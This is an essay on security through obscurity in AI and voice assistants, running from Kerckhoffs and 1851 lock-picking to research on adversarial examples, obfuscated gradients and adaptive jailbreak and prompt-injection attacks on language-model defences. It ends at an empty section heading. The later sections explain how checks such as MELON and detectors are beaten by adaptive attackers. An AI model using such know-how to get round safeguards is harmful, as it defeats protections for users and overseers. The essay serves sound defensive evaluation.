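# Security through obscurity in AI and voice systems: what concealment protects and where it fails

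## What security through obscurity means and what an AI or voice system can hide

Security through obscurity means protecting a system by keeping its design, internals or entry points unknown to attackers. A company that writes its own encryption method and refuses to publish it relies on obscurity. So does a web developer who leaves an administrator's page without a password at an address no other page links to. MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, applies the label to any protection whose strength depends so heavily on obscurity that knowing the algorithm or key data is enough to defeat it.

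A leak is therefore a good test of whether a system relied on obscurity. If knowing how the system works is enough to let an outsider in, obscurity was the protection. If the outsider still needs a password, the maker was only practising concealment, which means hiding details whether or not other protections exist. Security engineers disagree about how much concealment adds to those other protections.

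Makers of an AI system can conceal the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. A large model has billions of them. They can also conceal the instructions, cut-off values and connections to other software that surround the model, most of which the user never sees. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a useful case because anyone within earshot can send them input. Bispham (2020), in *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, points out that sound is harder to block than physical or network access, which locks and firewalls control.

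### Why a key is a better secret than a design

The standard objection to obscurity comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article on ciphers for the French army. The second of its six requirements for a military cipher, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) says in modern terms that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that everything else counts as public knowledge. A key is a small secret that is hard to guess and easy for its owner to replace if lost.

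Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices that officers needed to use a cipher, and he explicitly excluded the key. He worried that an army would risk losing a secret dictionary in every engagement if too many officers had it, even if nobody turned traitor. In practice, this meant only commanders-in-chief could use ciphers. He wanted the ministry of war to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy. His principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish the method. Petitcolas notes that designers only have to treat it as public while they create it.

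Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, gave the idea a mathematical form in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a family of transformations, each with a probability that the sender will choose it. The key is the choice of transformation. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, but not which one the sender chose. This assumption, "the enemy knows the system", is now called Shannon's maxim.

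Real codebreakers often don't know which system they face, and Shannon took up that objection. His answer was that the missing knowledge amounts to a bit more key. Suppose a codebreaker knows only that the sender used one of three types of cipher. The type is then the first part of the key, and the total uncertainty is

H(type, key) = H(type) + H(key | type)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits (each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities). With three types, H(type) is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 88 bits. So hiding the type at most triples the number of possibilities. One extra random letter in a password multiplies them by 26.

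A badly designed cipher can be weak even if it has a large number of keys. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough, in principle, to determine the key of the same letter-swapping cipher. His calculation doesn't apply to an entirely new design, because the enemy cannot assign a probability to something nobody has described. For that case he relied on experience, writing that a designer "must expect his system to be found out eventually". If the system is a single fixed operation with no key, it offers no protection once it is found out, because the codebreaker then has the same information as the intended reader.

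A key is easier to protect than a design partly because it is small. A modern 128-bit key fits in 16 bytes and can sit in one guarded chip, whereas everyone who builds, tests or repairs a product needs to see some of its design. One can also calculate how hard a random key is to guess. There are 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and a machine that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a design, because engineers reuse textbook methods and standard parts. A short secret is no better than a hidden design if it isn't random. MITRE gives the example of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, which relies on a secret starting number for each connection. If the software picks predictable numbers, an attacker can guess them and hijack the connection.

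Keys are also replaceable. After a leak, the owner can generate a new key, while a leaked design requires new engineering and an update to every device in the field. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget this part of Kerckhoffs's third requirement. Kerckhoffs thought the freedom to change keys was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage that an army could not count on through a long campaign. The same doubt applies to a key burned into a chip at the factory.

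The last difference, that keys can vary between devices, matters most for consumer products. If each smart speaker has its own key, an attacker who extracts one key compromises only that speaker, while an attacker who works out the design learns something about every unit sold. Makers sometimes lose this advantage by building the same key into every copy of a program, a weakness that MITRE links to reliance on obscurity. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder turned the argument into a design rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In the passage that the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) reproduces, they write that keeping any widely distributed system secret is unrealistic, and that openness lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without weakening it.

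### One spoken command, step by step

When a user says "Hey Siri, send a message" to a phone, the microphone turns changes in air pressure into a small voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a filter removes frequencies higher than speech needs, and a converter samples the result thousands of times a second to produce a stream of numbers. The maker can leave the parts, the filter's cut-off frequency and the sampling rate unpublished, but anyone who buys the phone can open it, identify the parts and measure the other two.

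The numbers go to a wake-word detector, software that scans the sound all day for one phrase. Apple has published its detector's design. A small neural network on a low-power processor compares each slice of sound with 23 states: three for each of seven phonemes (basic speech sounds), one for silence and one for background. A second algorithm combines these results over time into a single score. The phone discards sound that clearly lacks the phrase and passes likely matches to a larger model for checking. It then checks the speaker by comparing the voice with a profile it built from five sample sentences during set-up.

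A voice trigger can have more than one threshold. Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a version in which a score between a lower and an upper threshold makes the phone more sensitive for a few seconds, in case the user repeats the phrase. Apple can also update the trigger from a server.

Apple's account of the layout omits the weights and threshold values, which are the main things a maker can hide at this step. The voice profile differs from one owner to the next, as a good key should, but people speak in front of others all day and cannot get a new voice after someone records them.

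Once the trigger fires, a speech recogniser turns the request into text. Apple's recogniser keeps several competing word sequences, which the phone uses to catch false alarms. A real request tends to produce one clear reading, while background noise produces many. A maker can hide the recogniser's weights, its training recordings and these candidate sequences. Some assistants instead use an audio-language model, a language model that takes sound as input, so there may be no separate transcript to inspect. If a language model handles the request, the maker usually also gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with the user's words.

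Finally, the assistant has to carry out the request. A voice agent is a voice assistant that can use tools, such as search or email, for its user. In a presentation on AI security, Vassilev shows a typical business set-up in which a language model is connected to documents, databases and the web, and can write email and call other programs. For our user, the model selects the messaging tool and fills in the recipient and text, and the phone contacts a server. Here the maker can hide the list of tools, undocumented commands (such as those left over from testing) and the servers' network addresses. The token the agent uses to log in to the user's account is also secret, but it is a proper key.

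Few of the other secrets come close to that standard. The table compares them, with the token in the last row.

| Hidden detail | Size | Replacement after a leak | Usually the same across devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Thousands to billions of numbers | Train a new model and distribute it | Yes |
| Wake-word thresholds | One or two numbers | Software update | Yes |
| System prompt | A few lines to many pages | Edit the text | Yes |
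| Undocumented command | A few words or bytes | Remove it in an update | Yes |
| Server address | One line | Move the server and update the devices | Yes |
| Access token (a key) | A short random string | Cancel it and issue another | No |

The short items are much easier to discover than the keys they resemble. An attacker can narrow down a threshold by trying sounds increasingly similar to the wake word. A device has to send out the server address every time it contacts the server. The system prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation, so the model the attacker is talking to has access to the secret.

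### Two meanings of "hidden attack surface"

A system's attack surface is every point at which an attacker can send something into it or get something out. Part of that surface may be hidden, which can mean two very different things.

Makers sometimes hide an entry point on purpose, such as an undocumented voice command. Web developers put values into form fields that the browser doesn't display, which MITRE lists as reliance on obscurity because anyone with a modified browser can change the values. Network administrators move a remote log-in service to an unusual port (a numbered entrance to a computer), or keep the port closed until a visitor tries to connect to other ports in an agreed order. Miessler's *Disambiguation of Security and Obscurity* uses both port techniques as examples of how obscurity lowers the chance of a successful attack.

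In other cases neither the maker nor the user knew that the entry point existed. Bispham traces part of the weakness of voice assistants to "unintended functionality" in the technology that imitates human speech and language processing. Makers want assistants to respond to natural speech as flexibly as possible, which conflicts with the usual security advice to distrust user input. As a result, a device may act on sounds that people find meaningless or take to mean something else. An unintended channel is an input that a device accepts although its designers did not mean it to. Ultrasound and light are further examples.

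Concealment is a defence only when it is deliberate. A maker who hides a command knows it exists and can log its use, put a password on it or remove it. The maker can't do this for a channel nobody has noticed, so only luck protects users until an attacker finds it. The attacker then knows about a channel in the product that the company doesn't.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) places a range of "gray-box" attackers in between, such as one who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Developers who keep the internals secret are trying to limit attackers to black-box access.

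A toy wake-word detector shows what they gain by moving along that range. It turns each recording into 1,000 numbers, multiplies each number by its own weight, either +0.02 or −0.02, and adds up the results. The device wakes if the total reaches 0.60. A recording of an unrelated sentence scores 0.45.

A white-box attacker looks up the sign of each weight and shifts each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.20, to 0.65, and the device wakes. Each number has changed so little that a person listening might not notice. The altered recording is an adversarial example, an input changed to make a model misread it, often in ways a person would barely notice. Real speech models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but a white-box attacker can still calculate which small changes push the output in the desired direction.

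The black-box attacker doesn't know the signs of the weights. That hardly matters here if the device reports its score, because the attacker can change one input number at a time, watch the score, and work out all the weights after 1,001 tries. Recovering them takes longer if the device only wakes or stays silent.

The attacker can also train a similar detector and build the attack on this surrogate model instead of the hidden one. If the attack then works on the target, it is said to transfer. In the toy case, each change raises the target's score where the two models agree on the sign of a weight and lowers it where they disagree. If they agree on a share *a* of the weights, the target's score rises by 0.20 × (2*a* − 1). With 90% agreement the rise is 0.16, so the score reaches 0.61 and the device wakes. With 80% agreement the score reaches only 0.57 and the attack fails. How much hidden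 weights protect against this kind of attack therefore depends on how alike separately trained models are, which can only be determined by experiment.

A maker can conceal a defence as well as a model. Suppose the toy detector first rounds every number to the nearest 0.05, and the numbers in the recording are already multiples of 0.05. The rounding then erases shifts of 0.01. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can shift just 200 of the numbers by 0.05 each and gain the same 0.20 as before. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST advises developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have a history of publishing defences that withstood only weaker attacks.

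## The arguments for and against concealment

People argued about whether to publish security flaws long before computers existed. In London in 1851, an argument about locks started when an American locksmith opened two that were reputed to be unpickable.

### Hobbs and the locks of 1851

Alfred Charles Hobbs represented the American lockmakers Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition. He tried to pick Chubb & Son's "detector lock" and a lock that Bramah & Co. had displayed in its Piccadilly window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of these contests, reports that Hobbs opened the Chubb lock within 30 minutes, although the firm disputed the result. The Bramah lock took him 51 hours over 16 days.

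Critics worried that discussing weak locks openly would teach burglars how to break in. In 1853 Hobbs and Dodd replied in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". (People usually credit the line to Hobbs, but George Dodd put the text together and Hobbs corrected the proofs.) They argued that dishonest people will be the first to use a weakness, so silence mostly keeps honest buyers ignorant. They compared this to recent reports on how London milkmen adulterated their milk, which informed customers but taught the milkmen nothing new.

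The critics wanted silence about the locks' weakness, not their design. Both firms had patented their locks, and a German encyclopaedia of 1842 had devoted a dozen pages to Bramah's, with engravings of all the parts. But the weakness was already in print too. According to Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the picking method nearly twenty years earlier. The treatise adds that very few people knew this, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes", and that Hobbs then taught the method to every lock-picker in England with the tools and dexterity to use it. The little-read article had therefore given burglars little help, but it hadn't led Bramah's firm to replace the lock in its window either.

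It is unclear whether the publicity made anyone safer. Hobbs had sole access to the Bramah lock for 16 days and left an instrument in the keyhole throughout, which no burglar could do. Burglars could also use a crowbar instead of picking the lock. Churchill doubts that the contests improved lock design or public confidence as much as the firms had hoped. The episode does show that a lock can keep its reputation for decades because nobody skilled enough has seriously tried to pick it.

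### Do outsiders find faults sooner?

Applied to software, Hobbs's argument is that with enough people looking, somebody will spot each bug quickly. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes practices that grew out of this idea. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. NIST chooses new encryption methods through competitions that require every entrant to publish its design. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, then publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. The paper also cites a caveat from the security writer Bruce Schneier, that open code only helps if people study it and developers fix the flaws those people find.

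Attackers can study open code too. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argues that under certain conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He starts from the result that after t hours of testing and fixing, a large program fails at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. Ten times the testing cuts the failure rate to a tenth.

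Now suppose the maker hides the source code, so that every bug takes λ times as long to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. With λ = 5, a bug that used to take ten minutes takes fifty. The same t hours of testing now do the work of only t/λ hours, which leaves more bugs in the program. Someone with the source code would find them at a rate of λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have the source code either, and is λ times slower:

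(1/λ) × λK/t = K/t

The attacker ends up in the same position as before only if there are many independent bugs, people find them at random, the maker fixes each one immediately, and testers and attackers face the same handicap.

That last condition seems wrong for a company whose staff can read the code. If they did all the testing, hiding the code would cut the attacker's rate to K/(λt). Anderson answers that a few dozen employees test a product for some months, and then tens of thousands of outside users try it without the source. Even with λ = 100, the outsiders' testing soon far outweighs the staff's. This argument assumes that in-house testing is scarce and expensive. A firm that could run enormous numbers of tests on its own code, for example with AI agents, would have a better case for keeping the code closed.

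The other conditions often fail as well. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. He once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent it arguing internally about which department was to blame. A large number of bugs can also favour the attacker. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and finds one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours removes about 1,000 bugs, and has roughly a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker found.

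His example of what happens without scrutiny is the processor that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry looked at these devices. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. This is good evidence that obscurity had let faults accumulate. A bank might answer that the devices were still useful for two decades despite their flaws.

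Anderson's calculation treats all bug hunters alike. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, separate them by motive. In their model, each hacker chooses at most one system to examine. Good hackers report what they find, while bad ones exploit or sell it, which usually pays far better. Only closed systems cost anything to examine. Among hackers who examine the same system, more skilled ones are more likely to find the flaw first, and skill has the same distribution among good and bad hackers.

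Closed systems take more effort or expense to examine, which deters good hackers more than bad ones because the good ones have less to gain. Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, when no hacker would do better by changing strategy, a bad hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes there are enough hackers that almost every system gets examined. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. The proof also assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems without any effort or expense, and it doesn't carry over directly if everyone faces even a little.

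The model doesn't count delay as a benefit because it covers only who finds a flaw first, not how long that takes. It fits a popular smart speaker much better than a small website that skilled hackers would ignore. But Park and Park define openness broadly enough to include paying for reports and promising not to sue researchers, both of which a company could do without publishing any weights.

### False confidence and shared secrets

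Secrecy can also discourage companies from fixing bugs. Park and Park quote a 2004 passage in which Schneier recalls that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and wouldn't bother fixing them, because they believed secrecy would protect them. Customers didn't know any better and bought the products.

A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, describes a case in which testers tell a team that its web addresses contain record numbers, which a visitor can change to see someone else's records. The team encodes the numbers in base64, a standard format that anyone can decode. The addresses now look like junk, so the company's own quality checkers stop noticing the problem, but attackers recognise base64 at once and can still change the numbers.

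Firms also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to attackers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats whether disclosure helps or hurts security as largely separate from whether it helps or hurts the firm against its competitors. A firm can easily cite security when its real motive is competitive. When an antitrust settlement made Microsoft share technical information with rivals, except where disclosure might harm security, Anderson noted drily that the company was discovering many more security-relevant parts of its systems than anyone had thought.

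DVDs show the danger of relying on a secret shared by every copy, as Pavlovic (2011) recounts in *Gaming security by obscurity*. Film companies encrypted the discs to stop copying, but a player can't show the film without the key, so every disc had to contain the key, and the protection depended on hiding where it was. Programmers who wanted to watch DVDs on Linux computers worked out the scheme. The industry couldn't recall the discs already sold, so it went to court instead, in a series of cases that ended in 2004. The encryption was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds by trying all the possibilities.

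Pavlovic also argues that a program is harder to hide than a key, even though a computer stores both as strings of bits. Encrypted data only has to stay unreadable until someone decrypts it with the key, whereas a disguised program has to stay unreadable while it runs. Theorists proved in 2001 that some programs inevitably reveal their own code when they run. The proof doesn't rule out every disguise, but it is a bad sign for a maker who ships the same wake-word detector in millions of speakers and hopes nobody will take it apart.

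### What hiding can buy

The best argument for concealment is that most attackers aren't very persistent. Many run the same script against every site they can find and move on when it fails. WordPress blogs keep user accounts in a database table called wp_users unless the owner changes the prefix. In 2015 one blogger had changed it, and was also running a plugin with a flaw that let outsiders copy the database. Attackers wrecked other sites that used the plugin, but his survived until he updated the plugin a few days later. When he later tried a published version of the attack on his own site, it failed because it couldn't find the table. Changing the prefix hadn't fixed the flaw, though, and an attacker who looked up the table's real name could probably have got in.

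He concluded that obscurity is bad only as the sole protection and good as an extra layer. In the Hacker News discussion of his post, one supporter had seen the same effect from moving a remote log-in service to an unusual port. The move keeps most automated attempts out of the logs, so staff get fewer false alarms and a targeted attack stands out. Another pointed out that nobody can investigate 800 failed log-ins a minute, but someone can look into each one if failures are rare. Hiding the port therefore helps people notice an attacker even when it doesn't stop one. One man who had used an unusual port for about 30 years disagreed that this counts as security, and said it was good only for quiet logs.

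Some commenters thought AI had made obscurity nearly worthless. One took the opposite view, arguing that attackers now pay AI companies for attention by the token, a unit of text. He offered no measurements, but he would bet that working out a hidden program takes many more tokens than reading its source. In Anderson's terms, this would mean that λ is well above 1 for AI attackers too.

A blogger stated Kerckhoffs's principle as "security only through obscurity is bad", and a commenter objected that this misstated the principle. Another added that Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers, not security in general. Both are right. A system can satisfy the blogger's version by adding any second protection, however weak, whereas Kerckhoffs's principle requires the protections that remain after a leak to be enough on their own.

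Other objections were about people. In a large company, some staff may not know that hiding a name is only an extra measure, and may skip the real protection. A team with little time should fix known flaws before it renames tables. One commenter complained that "it adds a bit of delay" can justify an infinite amount of junk that somebody has to maintain.

The law professor Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) starts from two slogans that can't both be true everywhere, "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), he traces the clash to the different assumptions of an open-source camp and a military camp, then rates the relevant factors as high or low rather than numerically. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack, and concealment works better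 when L is low.

How much an attacker can learn from repeated attempts differs a lot between parts of the same voice assistant. An attacker can learn a lot about the wake-word threshold by testing a device at home, where nobody is watching. A check that runs on the company's server is a better candidate for concealment, because the company can count the attempts and block the account before the attacker has learned much.

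Swire concluded that there is no "logical or necessary difference" between computer security and physical security. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, told him this was wrong, because you would know if someone stole your chair but might not know if someone hacked you. This objection is especially relevant to concealment, because a company that relies on a secret needs to know whether it is still secret, and a careful thief can copy it without the company noticing.

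Pavlovic makes the boldest case for hiding. He compares Kerckhoffs's principle to a card game in which players hide their cards but know how everyone else plays. Real poker players also hide their habits and study their opponents', and he thinks defenders should do the same. He describes a game in which two players push against each other's borders with equal force. The defender loses by only guarding a compact fortress, because the attacker can see where it is weakest, but wins in the long run by giving up a little ground as bait and watching how the attacker takes it.

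This holds if the defender has ground to spare and the attacker takes every bait, and Pavlovic says that real attackers are not so simple. He calls the game a toy model and qualifies his conclusion with "if confirmed". The game also supports studying attackers more than hiding from them, since the defender wins by seeing more. He also proposes building systems for which an attack is easy to run but very hard to invent. That proposal assumes that the attacker can read all the code, so it isn't an argument for concealment.

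### What this history implies for transparent AI

Hall and colleagues accept that a firm may well make attacks harder if it builds in the best protections available and then keeps the design secret. But they object to relying on secrecy, and they draw three lessons for AI from the history of computer security.

Hall and colleagues want AI developers to publish a threat model that states which attacks a system should withstand and which it won't. They find developers better at describing the attacks a system should withstand than the ones it won't. For a voice assistant, the threat model might warn that the voice check won't stop a good recording of the owner. Hall and colleagues also want developers to let outsiders test models. The terms of service of many prominent AI products forbid or discourage such tests, much as software companies once threatened people who reported bugs. Most users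 can't judge an AI system for themselves, and some can't avoid it, for example when a welfare office uses one. Hall and colleagues think this calls for public checks like those that certification provides in civil engineering.

They also identify two limits to the comparison. Engineers can usually publish how a program works without publishing its users' data, but a trained model mixes the two, and releasing even part of the weights may expose private training data. Publishing the measure a model optimises can also make the model less useful, because people start to game the measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this in security research, though spam filters have much the same problem once spammers learn their rules.

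Difficulty of repair may be the most important difference. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because flaws in AI and biosecurity are both hard to fix. Anderson's result holds only if makers fix bugs as soon as anyone finds them. If a fix requires retraining a model and takes months, publishing the flaw on the first day gives attackers those months to exploit it. That is an argument for delaying publication longer, but it doesn't justify keeping testers out, since a firm can't start a repair until someone tells it about the flaw.

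### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a voice assistant has an undocumented test command that unlocks the front door. Let p be the chance that an attacker knows the command, a the chance that an attack succeeds with it, and b the chance that an attack succeeds without it. The total risk is

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b

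If a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the risk is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 when the secret is well kept (p = 0.1) and 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73 when it is mostly out (p = 0.9). Concealment greatly reduces the risk in this example, but the owner's safety then depends on p, which, as Aitel's objection implies, the maker can't observe.

Now the maker also requires the owner to confirm on a phone before the door opens, which stops nine attacks in ten. Both success rates fall tenfold, and so does the risk, to 0.017 and 0.073. The leaked system with the phone check is safer than the secret one without it.

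This assumes independence, meaning that the phone check works equally well whether or not the attacker knows the command, which could easily be false. Perhaps the engineers who wrote the test command also made it skip the confirmation to test doors quickly. Then b falls to 0.01 but a stays at 0.8.

| Second protection | Risk at p = 0.1 | Risk at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Stops nine in ten attacks, whatever the attacker knows | 0.017 | 0.073 |
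| Stops nine in ten attacks, but the secret command skips it | 0.089 | 0.721 |

In the last row, the phone check roughly halves the risk while the secret is kept but barely reduces it after a leak, when the owner needs the check.

The same formula can be used to estimate the effect of false confidence. Suppose a team trusts its secret (p = 0.1) and uses a check that stops only half of all attacks. Its risk is 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.085. Another team publishes everything, so p = 1, but builds a check that stops nine in ten attacks. Its risk is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, slightly lower than the first team's. A team that hid the command and also built the better check would have the lowest risk, at 0.017, so the case against concealment here depends entirely on whether secrecy makes people careless.

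An average can also hide the danger of a shared secret. Suppose each of a million speakers is attacked once, with p = 0.1 and no second protection. If every speaker has its own secret and the secrets leak independently, about 170,000 attacks succeed, give or take a thousand. If they all share one secret, about 100,000 succeed if it stays secret and about 800,000 if it leaks. The average is still 170,000, but nine times out of ten the maker sees the lower figure and may well take it as proof that the secret is working.

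## Formal models of what concealment is worth

The front-door example used invented success rates, but researchers can measure such rates on real models. They run an ordinary attack and a better one on the same model and compare the damage.

### Obscurity as a gap between two attackers

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned this comparison into a definition. They start with an ideal attacker, who may change each input by up to a fixed small amount and always finds the most damaging change. Call the model's average error against this attacker L. A real attacker f searches with some particular method and misses some of the damaging changes, so the error it causes, L̂(f), is usually lower. The model's obscurity to that attacker is the difference:

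Obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f)

Nobody can compute L for a large model, because that would mean checking every permitted change to every input. But the ideal attacker does at least as well as any real one, so a stronger attack gives a minimum value for the obscurity. Suppose a developer tests a speech recogniser on 1,000 recordings and reports 90% robustness because a weak attack makes it mistranscribe 100 of them. A stronger attack within the same limits then makes it mistranscribe 700. L is at least 70% and L̂ for the weak attack is 10%, so at least 60 percentage points of the apparent robustness were obscurity. The figure could be as high as 90 points if the ideal attacker would make the recogniser mistranscribe all 1,000.

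This meaning of obscurity is broader than keeping a design secret. Uesato and colleagues had full access to most of the models they attacked, including the weights. Earlier attacks had missed the weak spots only because they searched badly. Both meanings apply when an attack fails because the attacker lacks some fact about the defence. An experimenter can then measure what the secret was worth by running the attack with and without that fact and comparing the results.

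Uesato and colleagues re-tested five published ways of protecting image classifiers. The table shows how many altered images each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack | Obscurity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned denoiser | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | 75% | Under 10% | 65 points |
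| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Under 1% | 35 points |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Training on adversarial examples | 47% | 47% at most | 0 points |

The denoiser, a network that tries to remove an attacker's changes before the classifier sees the image, had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks. The attackers there had no access to the models and didn't know which defence they faced. In the re-test, the denoiser kept 75% accuracy against an attack built on the classifier alone, but 0% against one built on the classifier and denoiser together. So only ignorance of the denoiser had held attackers back.

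Training on adversarial examples, the last row, gave a different result. Uesato and colleagues tried a second kind of attack on that model, and it succeeded where the first had failed on only 0.2% of images, so the original test had apparently found most of the weak spots. Low obscurity makes a robustness figure believable, but it doesn't make the model safe. This model still got more than half the altered images wrong.

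### Defences built on hidden gradients

Most attacks on a model with known weights use its gradient, which lists how much the error would change if each number in the input rose slightly on its own. For the toy wake-word detector, the gradient of the score is its list of weights. An attack program changes the input a little in the direction the gradient indicates, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

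A designer can spoil the gradient without removing any weak spots. Rounding the input, as the toy detector did, makes the gradient zero or undefined. Random choices in the defence make it differ on every run. A very long calculation can shrink it to nothing or make it too large to use.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for these effects in nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with a claim of robustness against white-box attackers. Seven turned out to depend on spoiled gradients. New attacks, still within the limits each paper had set, cut the accuracy of six to between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%. The remaining two defences, which both trained the model on adversarial examples, held up as their papers had reported, at 47% and about 15%. (The nine papers used different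 images and allowed different amounts of change, so these figures aren't a ranking.)

One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had considered an attack that took all the random choices into account, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later ran such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Another defence, thermometer encoding, made the model easier to attack. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, which spoils the gradient. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, whereas the same kind of training without the encoding gives about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the model had only learned to resist weak ones. The training process itself produced the false confidence described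 in the previous section, without anyone becoming lazy.

An attack built on a different model cut the thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack left it at 80%. This was an early warning sign. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been failing for a technical reason. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as random guessing that finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. A developer can run these checks without knowing L.

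They also argue that any convincing test should give the attacker the model's architecture, its training method and the ability to send queries. That leaves only the weights, the training data and the values of any random choices as things a developer may fairly assume the attacker doesn't know. They would not count a defence as more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is right if the question is whether weak spots exist, but it is less helpful to the owner of a small website whose attackers give up after one try.

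### The 2025 re-test of language-model defences

Seven years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on language models, with much the same result. It tested 12 defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its maker's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to turn it against its user.

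Most of the 12 papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often by replaying a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let each attack adjust to the defence over many rounds, with plenty of computing power. Success rose above 90% for most of the defences:

| Type of defence | Example | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
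| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | Not stated | 71% |
| A secret check | MELON | Not stated | 76% to 95% |

By Uesato's definition, at least 94 points of MetaSecAlign's apparent robustness were obscurity, even though its designers had published how it works. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 human attackers. Together, the attackers broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them, so the automated figures are also minimum values.

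Tests of MELON give the clearest measure of how much secrecy helps a defense. MELON runs the model a second time with a substitute request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model tries to use the same tools as before. The check works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. Against a model protected by MELON, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code, a difference of 19 percentage points.

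MELON stopped 24% of attacks while the defence was secret and 5% after it leaked. The leak removed 19 percentage points, or about four-fifths of the protection, but a persistent attacker who knew nothing about the defence already succeeded about three times in four. This was one defence on one model, so the relative contributions of persistence and knowledge could well differ elsewhere.

One of the detectors, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary, but the adaptive attack beat it more than 90% of the time even though its internals were hidden. However, the attacker received the detectors' verdicts and confidence scores after each try. A company that shows outsiders neither would be harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop some careless attackers.

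Any measurement of how much of a defence's robustness comes from obscurity is a minimum that can only rise as attacks improve, and they are improving quickly. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. Some defences have done better under adaptive attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports over 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep a secret. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter written in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. In a small preliminary test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks on a defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before they adapted and 2.6% afterwards.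 There is no sign yet that the robustness of either defence came from obscurity.

### A game of hiding whether a model has a defence

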